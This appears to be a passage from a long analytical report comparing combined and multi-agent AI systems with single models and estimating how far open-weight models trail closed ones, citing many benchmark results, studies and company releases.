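Three methods did best overall, and all of them retrain the contributed models. Model Swarms starts with the 32 distilled students and repeatedly moves their weights towards the versions that score highest on practice questions. In Sparta Alignment, two models answer the same request, the other models judge the answers, and all the models then train on the winning and losing answers. Multi-agent finetuning trains the models on the drafts and criticisms they produce together, then chooses the final answer by vote.

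Model Swarms had the best average ranking, but it produces one small model, which answers each question with a single call and uses about 1/76 as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B. Sparta Alignment also needs only one call. These results are therefore good evidence that many people's work can go into one model, but weaker evidence for keeping many models running. Multi-agent finetuning, by contrast, keeps all 32 models running and makes 64 calls per question.

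The retrained systems had trained on examples from the subjects being tested, which gave them an advantage. To check how much this mattered, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on similar examples. It improved in four of the five groups but still lost in all five. However, they adjusted only 0.15% of its parameters and did not match the amount of training the combined systems received. They also gave Llama extra computation to revise its answers or reason for longer, and it lost again.

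The age of the contributed models is a bigger limitation, since 47 of the 61 build on Qwen 2.5 or Llama 3.1. In an additional test, the best combinations beat four newer open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, on exam questions, factual recall, safety and open-ended requests, but did worse on mathematics and difficult reasoning. This is impressive for such small models, although the newer models presumably had not been trained on these particular tasks. Feng and colleagues expect a pool of up-to-date contributions to keep up with frontier models, but they have not built one, and they did not test the best closed models.

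The combinations were especially good at questions about people's values. In Value Kaleidoscope, a model reads about a situation and judges whether it supports or opposes a particular value, such as honesty. Model Swarms scored 77.3% and Llama scored 56.3%. Always giving the more common answer would score 50.5%. The lead was smaller on a test of knowledge about local customs, where the best combination scored 68.6% and the best large model scored 64.8%.

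### Why routers got worse as the pool grew

Other methods generally improved as models were added, but Feng and colleagues' prompt router and trained router did not improve steadily and sometimes got worse. Each additional model gives a router another chance to choose badly. Models were also added from highest preliminary score to lowest, so each new one tended to be weaker than those already in the pool, and a bad choice hurt performance more.

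A cascade's accuracy on mathematics also fell as models were added, from 53.7% with two models to 38.2% with 32, because a weak model could give a wrong answer with high confidence and stop the search. Running every model and keeping the most confident answer avoided the decline, but one model supplied between 47% and 98% of the answers, depending on the task, so most of the others contributed little.

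Methods that retrain the models can combine what is useful from several of them, so they do not have to find the one right candidate. Their success cannot be fully explained by training on the tasks, because the trained router had that too.

Routing worked well when the pool contained an obvious specialist. Feng and colleagues ran each method on two coding tests using four versions of Qwen, with and without the one trained for programming. The routers gained more from the specialist than any other method did.

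In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks and found none that avoided these mistakes. The top five differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. A simple method that finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them came second, with an average accuracy of 76.95% against 77.01% for the winner. Even the best router on each benchmark scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which would choose a model with the right answer whenever the pool had one.

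Lu and colleagues favour the explanation that routers mostly learn which models are good in general. This is enough for easy questions, since almost any strong model will get them right. On hard questions, the only correct answer may come from a model that is usually worse, and the question's wording doesn't show which one. In their pool of nine models, questions that at most three could answer made up 14% of the test but accounted for about 65% of the gap between the routers and perfection.

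Expanding the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, using larger networks to read the questions, and fine-tuning those networks raised the accuracy of eight routers by an average of only 1.24 points. Luck explains little of the gap between these routers and a perfect one. A weak model will sometimes guess correctly, which makes a perfect router look better than any real one could be, but about 93% of the gap remained when Lu and colleagues asked each model ten times and used its majority answer. They suggest giving the router the beginning of each model's attempt before it chooses. This would give it better evidence, but several models would have to start work on every question, which would reduce the savings from routing.

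### What combined systems save

Many companies would accept slightly worse answers for much less money. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) reports savings of up to 60% in waiting time and 71% in cost, with accuracy within 2.5 to 4 points of a single model. Both maximum savings come from one experiment on detecting objects in drone video, in which a small model on a cheap device examined every frame and a larger one in the cloud examined some of them. The combined system's accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 28.8% for the large model alone.

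The other two experiments used language models, and their savings were smaller. One system fetched relevant passages for each question, then sent the question to either a small local model or GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024. Gravara and colleagues report that the system scored 2.5 points below GPT-4o mini alone, cost 27% less and answered 21% faster. The cost figure is doubtful because they give the same 27% saving for the system without the passages, but also say that fetching five passages made it 42% more expensive. If both figures are right, the full system costs about 4% more than GPT-4o mini (0.73 × 1.42 ≈ 1.04).

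The last system asked a model with 3 billion parameters each mathematics question several times and took a vote. With four answers, it got 80% right, compared with 84% for GPT-4o mini, and cost 43% less. With eight answers, it matched GPT-4o mini's accuracy, but it would have cost about 14% more if the cost doubled from four answers to eight, as it did from eight to sixteen. Accuracy fell with sixteen answers because common mistakes began to win the vote.

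These experiments show that combining models can save money on language tasks at somewhat lower quality, but not that a combination can match the better model at a lower cost. The language models tested are also old, and prices have changed since.

### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools and responding to what it finds. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools and instructions the same and limited the total number of steps.

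The study tested four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked alone, and a program joined their results without checking them. In centralised teams, one agent assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, all the agents discussed the work. Hybrid teams combined the centralised and decentralised approaches. The table gives the change in performance relative to a single agent.

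| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Research on the web | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | +5.6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis suits a team because several agents can search company filings, news and other sources at the same time. The average score rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a centralised team. A single agent had to search the sources one at a time and often did not search widely enough.

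The steps in each Minecraft task have to be done in order. A single agent made a wall from diorite, a type of stone, by looking up the recipe and putting six blocks on the crafting grid. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although the recipe took one step to find and every agent could see the inventory. The first two agents used up steps and messages without contributing anything.

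Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Single agents will pass that threshold on more tasks as models improve. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. A current model might do well enough on its own at financial analysis to remove much of the team's advantage, but confirming this would require rerunning the test.

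The study's formula for predicting performance explains only about 37% of the variation between configurations, but it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out configurations, so it is more useful for choosing a type of team than for predicting a score. The results for software repair and for a sixth set of tasks, done on a command line, rest on 20 tasks each, so one more success raises a score by five percentage points. The teams also had to fit extra communication within the limit on steps, an overhead that the study measured as ranging from 58% for independent agents to 515% for hybrid teams.

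### The same budget for one agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more strictly by giving single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, the text a model writes for itself before answering. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as who directed a film and then where that person studied. Single agents did as well as the teams or better.

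They explain this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If a single agent can make full use of everything it reads, the inequality implies that passing work between agents can lose information about the answer but never add any. In practice, models sometimes overlook things in long documents. Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when this happens or when the teams get more computation.

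A team that debates also produces several answers, which are useful even without the debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separated the two effects by reexamining nine published studies, including the two just described. One of the nine covered 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. Five agents were right 71.5% of the time after a debate, but a vote over their first answers, before the debate, was right 74.7% of the time.

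This pattern was common. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single answer, the team lost its lead once the single model's answer was chosen by a vote over several attempts. Across all the comparisons with a voting or budget-matched model, the teams were 4.2 points behind on average. In the budget-matched comparisons alone the gap was 1.2 points, and in Tran and Kiela's experiments it was 0.7, so in the most careful tests the teams are better described as about equal than as worse. Six of the nine studies are sceptical re-examinations of earlier claims, so they are not a random sample.

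Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model of why discussion helps some groups and harms others. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability a, and an agent with a right answer abandons it with probability b. Accuracy then moves towards:

p* = a / (a + b)

If each round corrects 30% of wrong answers (a) and spoils 10% of right ones (b), accuracy settles at 75% (p*). Agents that start at 60% accuracy rise to 66% after one round, but agents that start at 85% fall to 81%. This calculation unrealistically assumes that a and b stay constant however many agents agree, but it offers a plausible explanation for Kim and colleagues' finding that strong agents gain little from working with others. It also shows why an outside check helps. If a program tests every proposed change and rejects the bad ones, b falls towards zero and p* rises towards 100%.

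In a new experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated exam questions for three rounds and got 56.7% right. Voting over independent answers got about 58% right and used fewer tokens. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that debate has an advantage of more than 3.5 points. Debate clearly made unanimous errors more common, with all five agents ending up on the same wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five agents that never communicated.

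Debate ought to be more useful when each agent knows something the others do not. To test this, the same study had five agents choose among four candidates. All the agents saw criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw a few private criteria that favoured the right one. Debate reached the right choice 18.2% of the time, against 1.0% for a vote with almost the same budget, but both did worse than random guessing, which would score 25%. All five agents mentioned all their private criteria in only 6% of cases, so the group usually lacked the facts it needed.

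One copy of the model that saw all the criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time, using about a thirtieth of the tokens. A newer model would probably share its information better than Llama 3.1 8B. Even so, if a developer can give one model all the evidence, that is the first thing to try. Teams make more sense when the evidence is too long for one model to read reliably or when different people may see different parts of it.

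### Different models or copies of the best one

All the debates in that experiment were between copies of one model, so they provide little evidence about combining different ones. Feng and colleagues tested this directly, keeping the number of models at eight. They compared eight copies of their top-ranked model with two different models used four times each, four models used twice each, and eight different models. Averaged over four methods, eight different models did 14.5% better than eight copies of the top-ranked one. Drawing the models from more institutions or more countries gave gains of about 18%.

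This is the study's best evidence that variety itself helps, although the comparison is slightly biased against the identical copies. One of the four methods, Model Swarms, searches for better weights by comparing models that differ, so it has very little to compare when the models are copies.

Some combinations of models also solved more than 15% of the problems that none of the 32 models could solve alone. Giving the strongest single model 32 attempts at each problem, and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right, improved its results by only 0.8% to 3.7%, depending on the dataset.

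The gain can be small, however. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also mixed Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B. The two models' mistakes overlapped less than those of copies of the same model, as the theory predicts, but voting improved by only 0.3 points.

The quality of the additional models may matter as much as their variety, because variety helps a simple vote only when the models are fairly close in ability. Suppose the best model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. A majority of the three is right only 86.8% of the time, so the best model would do better alone. If the other two are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 92.8% of the time and outperforms the best model.

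### Fugu and the models it could not use

The leading models are close in ability, so a combination of them has better prospects. In June 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI released Fugu, which combines them and is sold through a single API. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, it is a language model trained to call other models, including further copies of itself. The Decoder published Sakana's scores for Fugu and a stronger version, Fugu Ultra, beside those of three models they draw on:

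| Test | Fugu Ultra | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 73.7 | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
| Command-line tasks (TerminalBench 2.1) | 82.1 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 |
| Short programs (LiveCodeBench) | 93.2 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 85.3 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 50.0 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 41.4 |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 58.7 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 56.1 |
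| Recall from long documents (MRCRv2) | 93.6 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 94.8 |

Across the 11 tests The Decoder lists, Fugu Ultra scores an average of 4.2 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8. But a customer could also use whichever of the three models is best for each kind of work, and Fugu Ultra's lead over that approach is only about 1.5 points. Choosing the right model for each test could therefore account for nearly two-thirds of its advantage over Opus, and combining models within a test could account for the rest. That remainder is largest in programming, where a system can run the code to see whether it works.

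Even these small differences are uncertain. The rivals' scores come from their own developers, who may have used different harnesses. Build Fast with AI, a commercial blog, noted that this could explain part of Fugu's 4.5-point lead over Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and that nobody had independently confirmed Fugu's scores at the time. The budgets also aren't equal, because Fugu can call several models on a task that each rival does alone. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* presents newer versions, including Fugu Ultra 2.0 and one for cybersecurity, again with the company's own results.

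The comparison also leaves out the strongest model of the time. Build Fast with AI reports a score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro for Claude Fable 5, 6.6 points above Fugu Ultra. Sakana could not include Fable 5 in the pool because it was not publicly available. According to The Decoder, Fugu would probably score higher with Fable 5 and the related model Mythos included. That seems likely, but it means that a combined system's performance can depend on whether a few companies, or the government that regulates them, allow access to their best models.

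### How long the lead lasts

Combined systems have outperformed the best single models, but quickly lost the lead. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. A system by Johan Land that combined several models scored 72.9%, and within days Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

Land's result shows that one developer using other companies' models could get close to the best score in the world. Deep Think's result shows how quickly a new release can overtake such a system. Land built his system without Deep Think and might have scored higher with it, so neither result shows that combining models had stopped helping. Deep Think is also a mode that uses a lot of extra computation on each question, so its score doesn't show that one quick answer can beat a complicated system.

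The same thing seems to have happened in mathematics. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating agents, scored 48% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6%, but Epoch had corrected the test in between, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If 42% of the problems in Google's test had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score would have been 58%, and Google's system would have solved 83% of the valid problems. That assumption is extreme, and Astra would still be ahead, but the real gap between the systems may be much smaller than the gap between their scores.

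ARC-AGI-3 shows much more clearly how the software around a model, called a harness, affects its performance. The test puts a system in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the goal by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that treats every company's model the same way, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model remembers.

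Here, changing only the software around the model made a difference of 37 points, which counts against the expectation that harnesses will soon stop mattering. The result does not favour combining different companies' models, though, since OpenAI designed the memory features for its own model. With only one score for the harness, it is also unclear which feature was responsible, or whether it would help as much with other models or ordinary office work.

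These cases suggest that a lead based on extra attempts or a clever division of labour often disappears with the next major model. Combined systems have better prospects when they add something the model cannot get from more training, such as a program that tests the model's work or documents that only some users may read. Teams of agents also have an advantage for now in wide searches that they can divide between them, although Kim and colleagues' results give reason to expect this benefit to shrink as single agents improve.

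A developer can try to keep a combined system ahead by putting each new model into it, which is how Fugu is meant to work. But settings chosen for the old model may not suit its replacement. In Gravara and colleagues' question-answering system, the best number of passages to fetch was five when most questions went to the stronger model and fifteen when most went to the weaker one. A new model that changed how the system divides questions between models would change that number too, so the developer would have to retest the whole system after every upgrade.

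## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Anyone who wants to build with models they can keep and alter has to use open-weight ones, so the quality of those models limits what an open stack can do. Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it.

### How researchers measure the lag

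The four-month figure that AI Central reports comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a difference of about 7 points.

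"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculates the index many times on random samples of the test results, and counts the open model as level if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of them. If Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would be six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released five months earlier. Because K2.6's score is uncertain, it could still count as level with a more recent model under Epoch's standard.

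Epoch also gives two reasons to think its estimate is too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. And the index covers only models with enough public results, while closed labs sometimes keep their best models to themselves.

Mozilla found that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on trends it fitted to data from the research organisation METR. METR measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to do it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, that was about 12 hours. In Mozilla's fit, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). An open model that far behind Opus 4.6 would manage about 7 hours. A model that completes half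 of all 12-hour tasks will also complete some longer ones, so Mozilla overstates the limit when it says neither model does the job past twelve hours.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the lag on cyberattacks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

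AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. So the cyber gap narrowed, while the general gap Epoch measured widened slightly. Both can be true because a developer can catch up in one skill while falling behind in others.

### Why the same gap can look small or large

A lag in months depends on which closed model the open one is compared with. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models took more than a year to reproduce GPT-4's abilities, which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B finally did. But Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. GPT-4 was 16 months old by then, while GPT-4o, the model Llama matched on his measure, had come out in May. (His chart begins that month, so it would miss an earlier match.)

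A lag in months also doesn't show how much the best closed models have improved since the one being matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with a GPT model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, but the lag would still have been 3.4 months if it had scored 70.

A gap measured in points includes the leader's latest jump, but its meaning depends on the scale. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September trailed the best closed one by three points on the Artificial Analysis index and five on Epoch's. A company can't tell from either number how often the weaker model will fail at the company's own tasks. Averages also hide large differences between skills. Kimi K3 ranked first for building web pages and scored 88.3 on command-line tasks, against 88.8 for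 GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% on finding several facts in a very long text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%.

The gap tends to look larger on professional work. Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on the Artificial Analysis test of occupational tasks. On the usual Elo scale, a 92-point lead means the stronger model wins about 63% of direct comparisons. A customer might not notice the difference in a single memo, but probably would over a year of reports.

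The gap can be even larger on unfamiliar work. When Amazon (2026) launched its own open-weight model, Ergo, it compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, with Claude Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro won by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark. But it lost by 58.6 to 85.3 on tasks that Amazon draws from its own businesses and keeps out of training data, failing nearly three times as often as Claude. This is consistent with Epoch's warning about private tests. However, Amazon ran both comparisons, sells a rival to Kimi and has invested heavily in Anthropic, so someone else should repeat them.

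### The gap in December 2026

Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, made the most recent general estimate of the gap. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and counted the days back from each open model to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On December 3, K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

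These lags grow by a day every day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when Moonshot AI first offered it through its API in October, and 64 days behind when the company published the weights on November 4.

Other tests show a longer lag. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber skills in October. Open models were about seven months behind on a test made up of questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall in the spring, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

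| What was measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | Best available each day | 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| General ability, April 2026 (Digital Watch, reporting CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
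| Cyberattacks, mid-2026 (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best tested | About 7 months |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

The rows use different tests and rules, so they do not form a trend. Open-weight models probably trail closed ones by three to four months on broad public tests, and by six months or more on cyber skills and visual reasoning.

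Comparing scores from different months can also mislead. In October K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index so that labs could not train on most of it. Later in November Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The ten-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2 may partly reflect the change of test.

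### Llama and the leaked Google memo

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and someone soon leaked them publicly. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 to fine-tune the smallest model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The result behaved much like ChatGPT. At the start of that year, it was common to assume that only a very large company could produce a useful chatbot.

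In May the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage over competitors. He thought volunteers were already solving problems Google was still struggling with, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

The engineer was right that outsiders could adapt a model cheaply once they had its weights, but he overestimated how good the results were. Later that month, the study *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned its confident style but little of its factual knowledge. Their answers initially fooled the people rating them. The next year Google began publishing the weights of its small Gemma models but kept its best models, Gemini, closed.

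When Meta released its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from the following year. The prediction proved wrong, and open-weight models continued to trail closed ones.

### DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss

OpenAI's leaders had become less open as their models improved. In 2023 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said the company had been wrong to share so much of its early research. That year its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in India that a small team with $10 million had no hope of competing with OpenAI at training foundation models, although he encouraged them to try.

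The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI had already introduced reasoning models with o1-preview but had kept both the method and the model's full reasoning secret. DeepSeek published R1's weights and explained how it had trained the model. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind o1-preview, counting from one release to the other.

Within days, Altman conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not their highest priority. He also expected OpenAI to keep its lead, but a smaller one than in previous years.

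OpenAI followed through in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger one scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, below the 145.8 of an open model that Alibaba had released in July. OpenAI had accepted that it should publish some weights, but it kept its stronger model, GPT-5, closed. GPT-5 came out two days after gpt-oss and scores 150.0.

### Meta changes direction twice

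Zuckerberg's prediction failed. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and that summer he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. People had counted on Meta to keep American open-weight models near the frontier, but its support depended on its business plans. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights. Muse Spark would have been one of the strongest open-weight models in the world. It scores 155.1 on Epoch's index, compared with 151.6 for the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which came out twelve days later.

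In August Meta published weights again, with Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the US government to lower barriers to open models. Meta now decides model by model whether to publish weights. This is very different from Zuckerberg's 2024 position, but it means Meta's move to closed models was not permanent.

### Kimi K3 and the end of a comfortable estimate

Before July 2026, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Then Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Arena, a site that ranks models by having people vote between anonymous answers, put K3 ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 for text in general. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model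 Works* is more cautious, reporting that K3 finished just behind Sol and Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Raschka puts it 95 days behind on the day Moonshot published the weights.

A week after the release, a joint British and American test showed that the Axios headline was exaggerated. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran K3 through the same 32-step network attack that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

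The testers also tested K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. An attacker who fully exploits such a flaw can run any code on the victim's machine. K3 did not fully exploit any of them, while the leading American models fully exploited 20 on average. These results are preliminary and come from few tests, but the difference is too large to be luck.

K3 still weakened the sceptics' case against open models. SemiAnalysis, which had published the Google memo, argued in August that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) accepts that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. Mozilla reports that Moonshot admitted K3 was less polished in conversation than its closed rivals.

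K3.1 Pro followed in October. It is K3 with further training after the main run, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). It passed Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on the Artificial Analysis index. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the software developer Willison wrote that no model with open weights, or with weights about to be released, had scored so highly against the frontier before. Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Within two weeks Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

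### Whether open models could lead

Raschka gives the lag at release for five open models, and it ranges from 64 to 175 days. But open models already lead on some tests. On AutomationBench-AA, an independently run test of agents, K3.1 Pro scored 73.3, compared with 69.5 for Opus 5.5 and 68.5 for GPT-6 Astra.

In Mozilla's fit, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, the overall lag would disappear in about 11 months. But Mozilla calls the calculation a simplified reproduction, and open models would never catch up if closed models improved at the same rate.

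A developer that favours open weights might not publish them if it trained the world's best model. Giving away a model that is a few months behind is a good way to win users from the leaders, but giving away the best one would let every competitor host it. Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private, and Alibaba, which built its reputation on open models, released Qwen4-Max in November through its API only. An open model could therefore take the lead only if a company able to build it also had a reason to release the weights.

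Keeping that lead would also be harder for an open developer, because closed competitors can use its published methods without publishing their own. OpenAI could use anything helpful in DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1, but DeepSeek had no comparable account of how OpenAI trained o1.

### How much distillation explains

Open models may depend on the closed models they are supposed to replace if they keep up partly by learning from those models' answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

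When *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, the company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Neither side has released enough for outsiders to check. Anthropic can see which accounts sent suspicious requests, but not what a company in Beijing did with the answers.

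DeepSeek's experiments show how powerful distillation can be. It trained two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The first, trained with reinforcement learning alone, solved 47.0% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. The second, trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, solved 72.6%. R1 itself solved 79.8%. So a few million exchanges could matter a great deal, even though they are a tiny share of the trillions of tokens in a model's training data.

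The student in that experiment was small, however, and DeepSeek had access to R1's full reasoning, which closed developers usually hide. In the same paper, reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher, raised DeepSeek's own large base model from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same problems. This is strong evidence that R1's reasoning did not have to come from o1, although the base model may have learned something from OpenAI models' answers on the web.

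Kimi K3's poor results on cyberattacks may be another sign of distillation, as The Decoder suggested in its headline. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which public users cannot do. A company that copied the public versions' output would have collected a lot of good code but few working attacks, so its model would be strong at ordinary programming and weak at exploits, as K3 is.

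K3.1 Pro makes this explanation less convincing. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training to limit misuse, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The company says the released model solves 81% of the problems on one hard security test, and that a version without the restrictions solved 90.5%. If that is true, Moonshot can train a model with strong cyber skills, and part of the cyber gap may now be deliberate.

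Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro to customers 52 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which left very little time to collect Fable 5.1's answers, train on them and test the result. Copying Fable 5.1 is therefore unlikely to be the main reason K3.1 Pro matched it, though Moonshot could have learned from earlier Claude models.

Followers also seem to need much less computing power. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5, which scored within two points of it less than six months later. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Distillation may explain some of the difference. Better training methods, many of which Chinese developers have published, may also contribute, as may knowing what has already worked for others.

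Distillation probably shortens the lag, but there is no good estimate of how much. To find out, Moonshot would have to train the same model with and without answers from another company's model and publish both results. Distillation alone is unlikely to put an open model ahead. DeepSeek's paper says that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, which cost far more than distillation.

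### One company behind each model

A small gap between open-weight and closed models is better evidence for openness than for modularity. K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Ergo each come from one company, which chose the design, gathered the data and trained the whole model. K3.1 Pro is a mixture of experts, but it is still a single model. Its success shows that a company can publish its best model and stay within a few months of the frontier, but not that a system built from many developers' parts can stay that close.

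Feng and colleagues' combination of 32 academic models is much closer to what supporters of modular AI want, but they did not test it against the best closed models. Cursor's Composer 2 is somewhere in between, since Moonshot trained the base model and Cursor adapted it. Open weights made that possible, but most of the model's ability still came from Moonshot's single large training run.

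## Who earns the money and who pays for the next model

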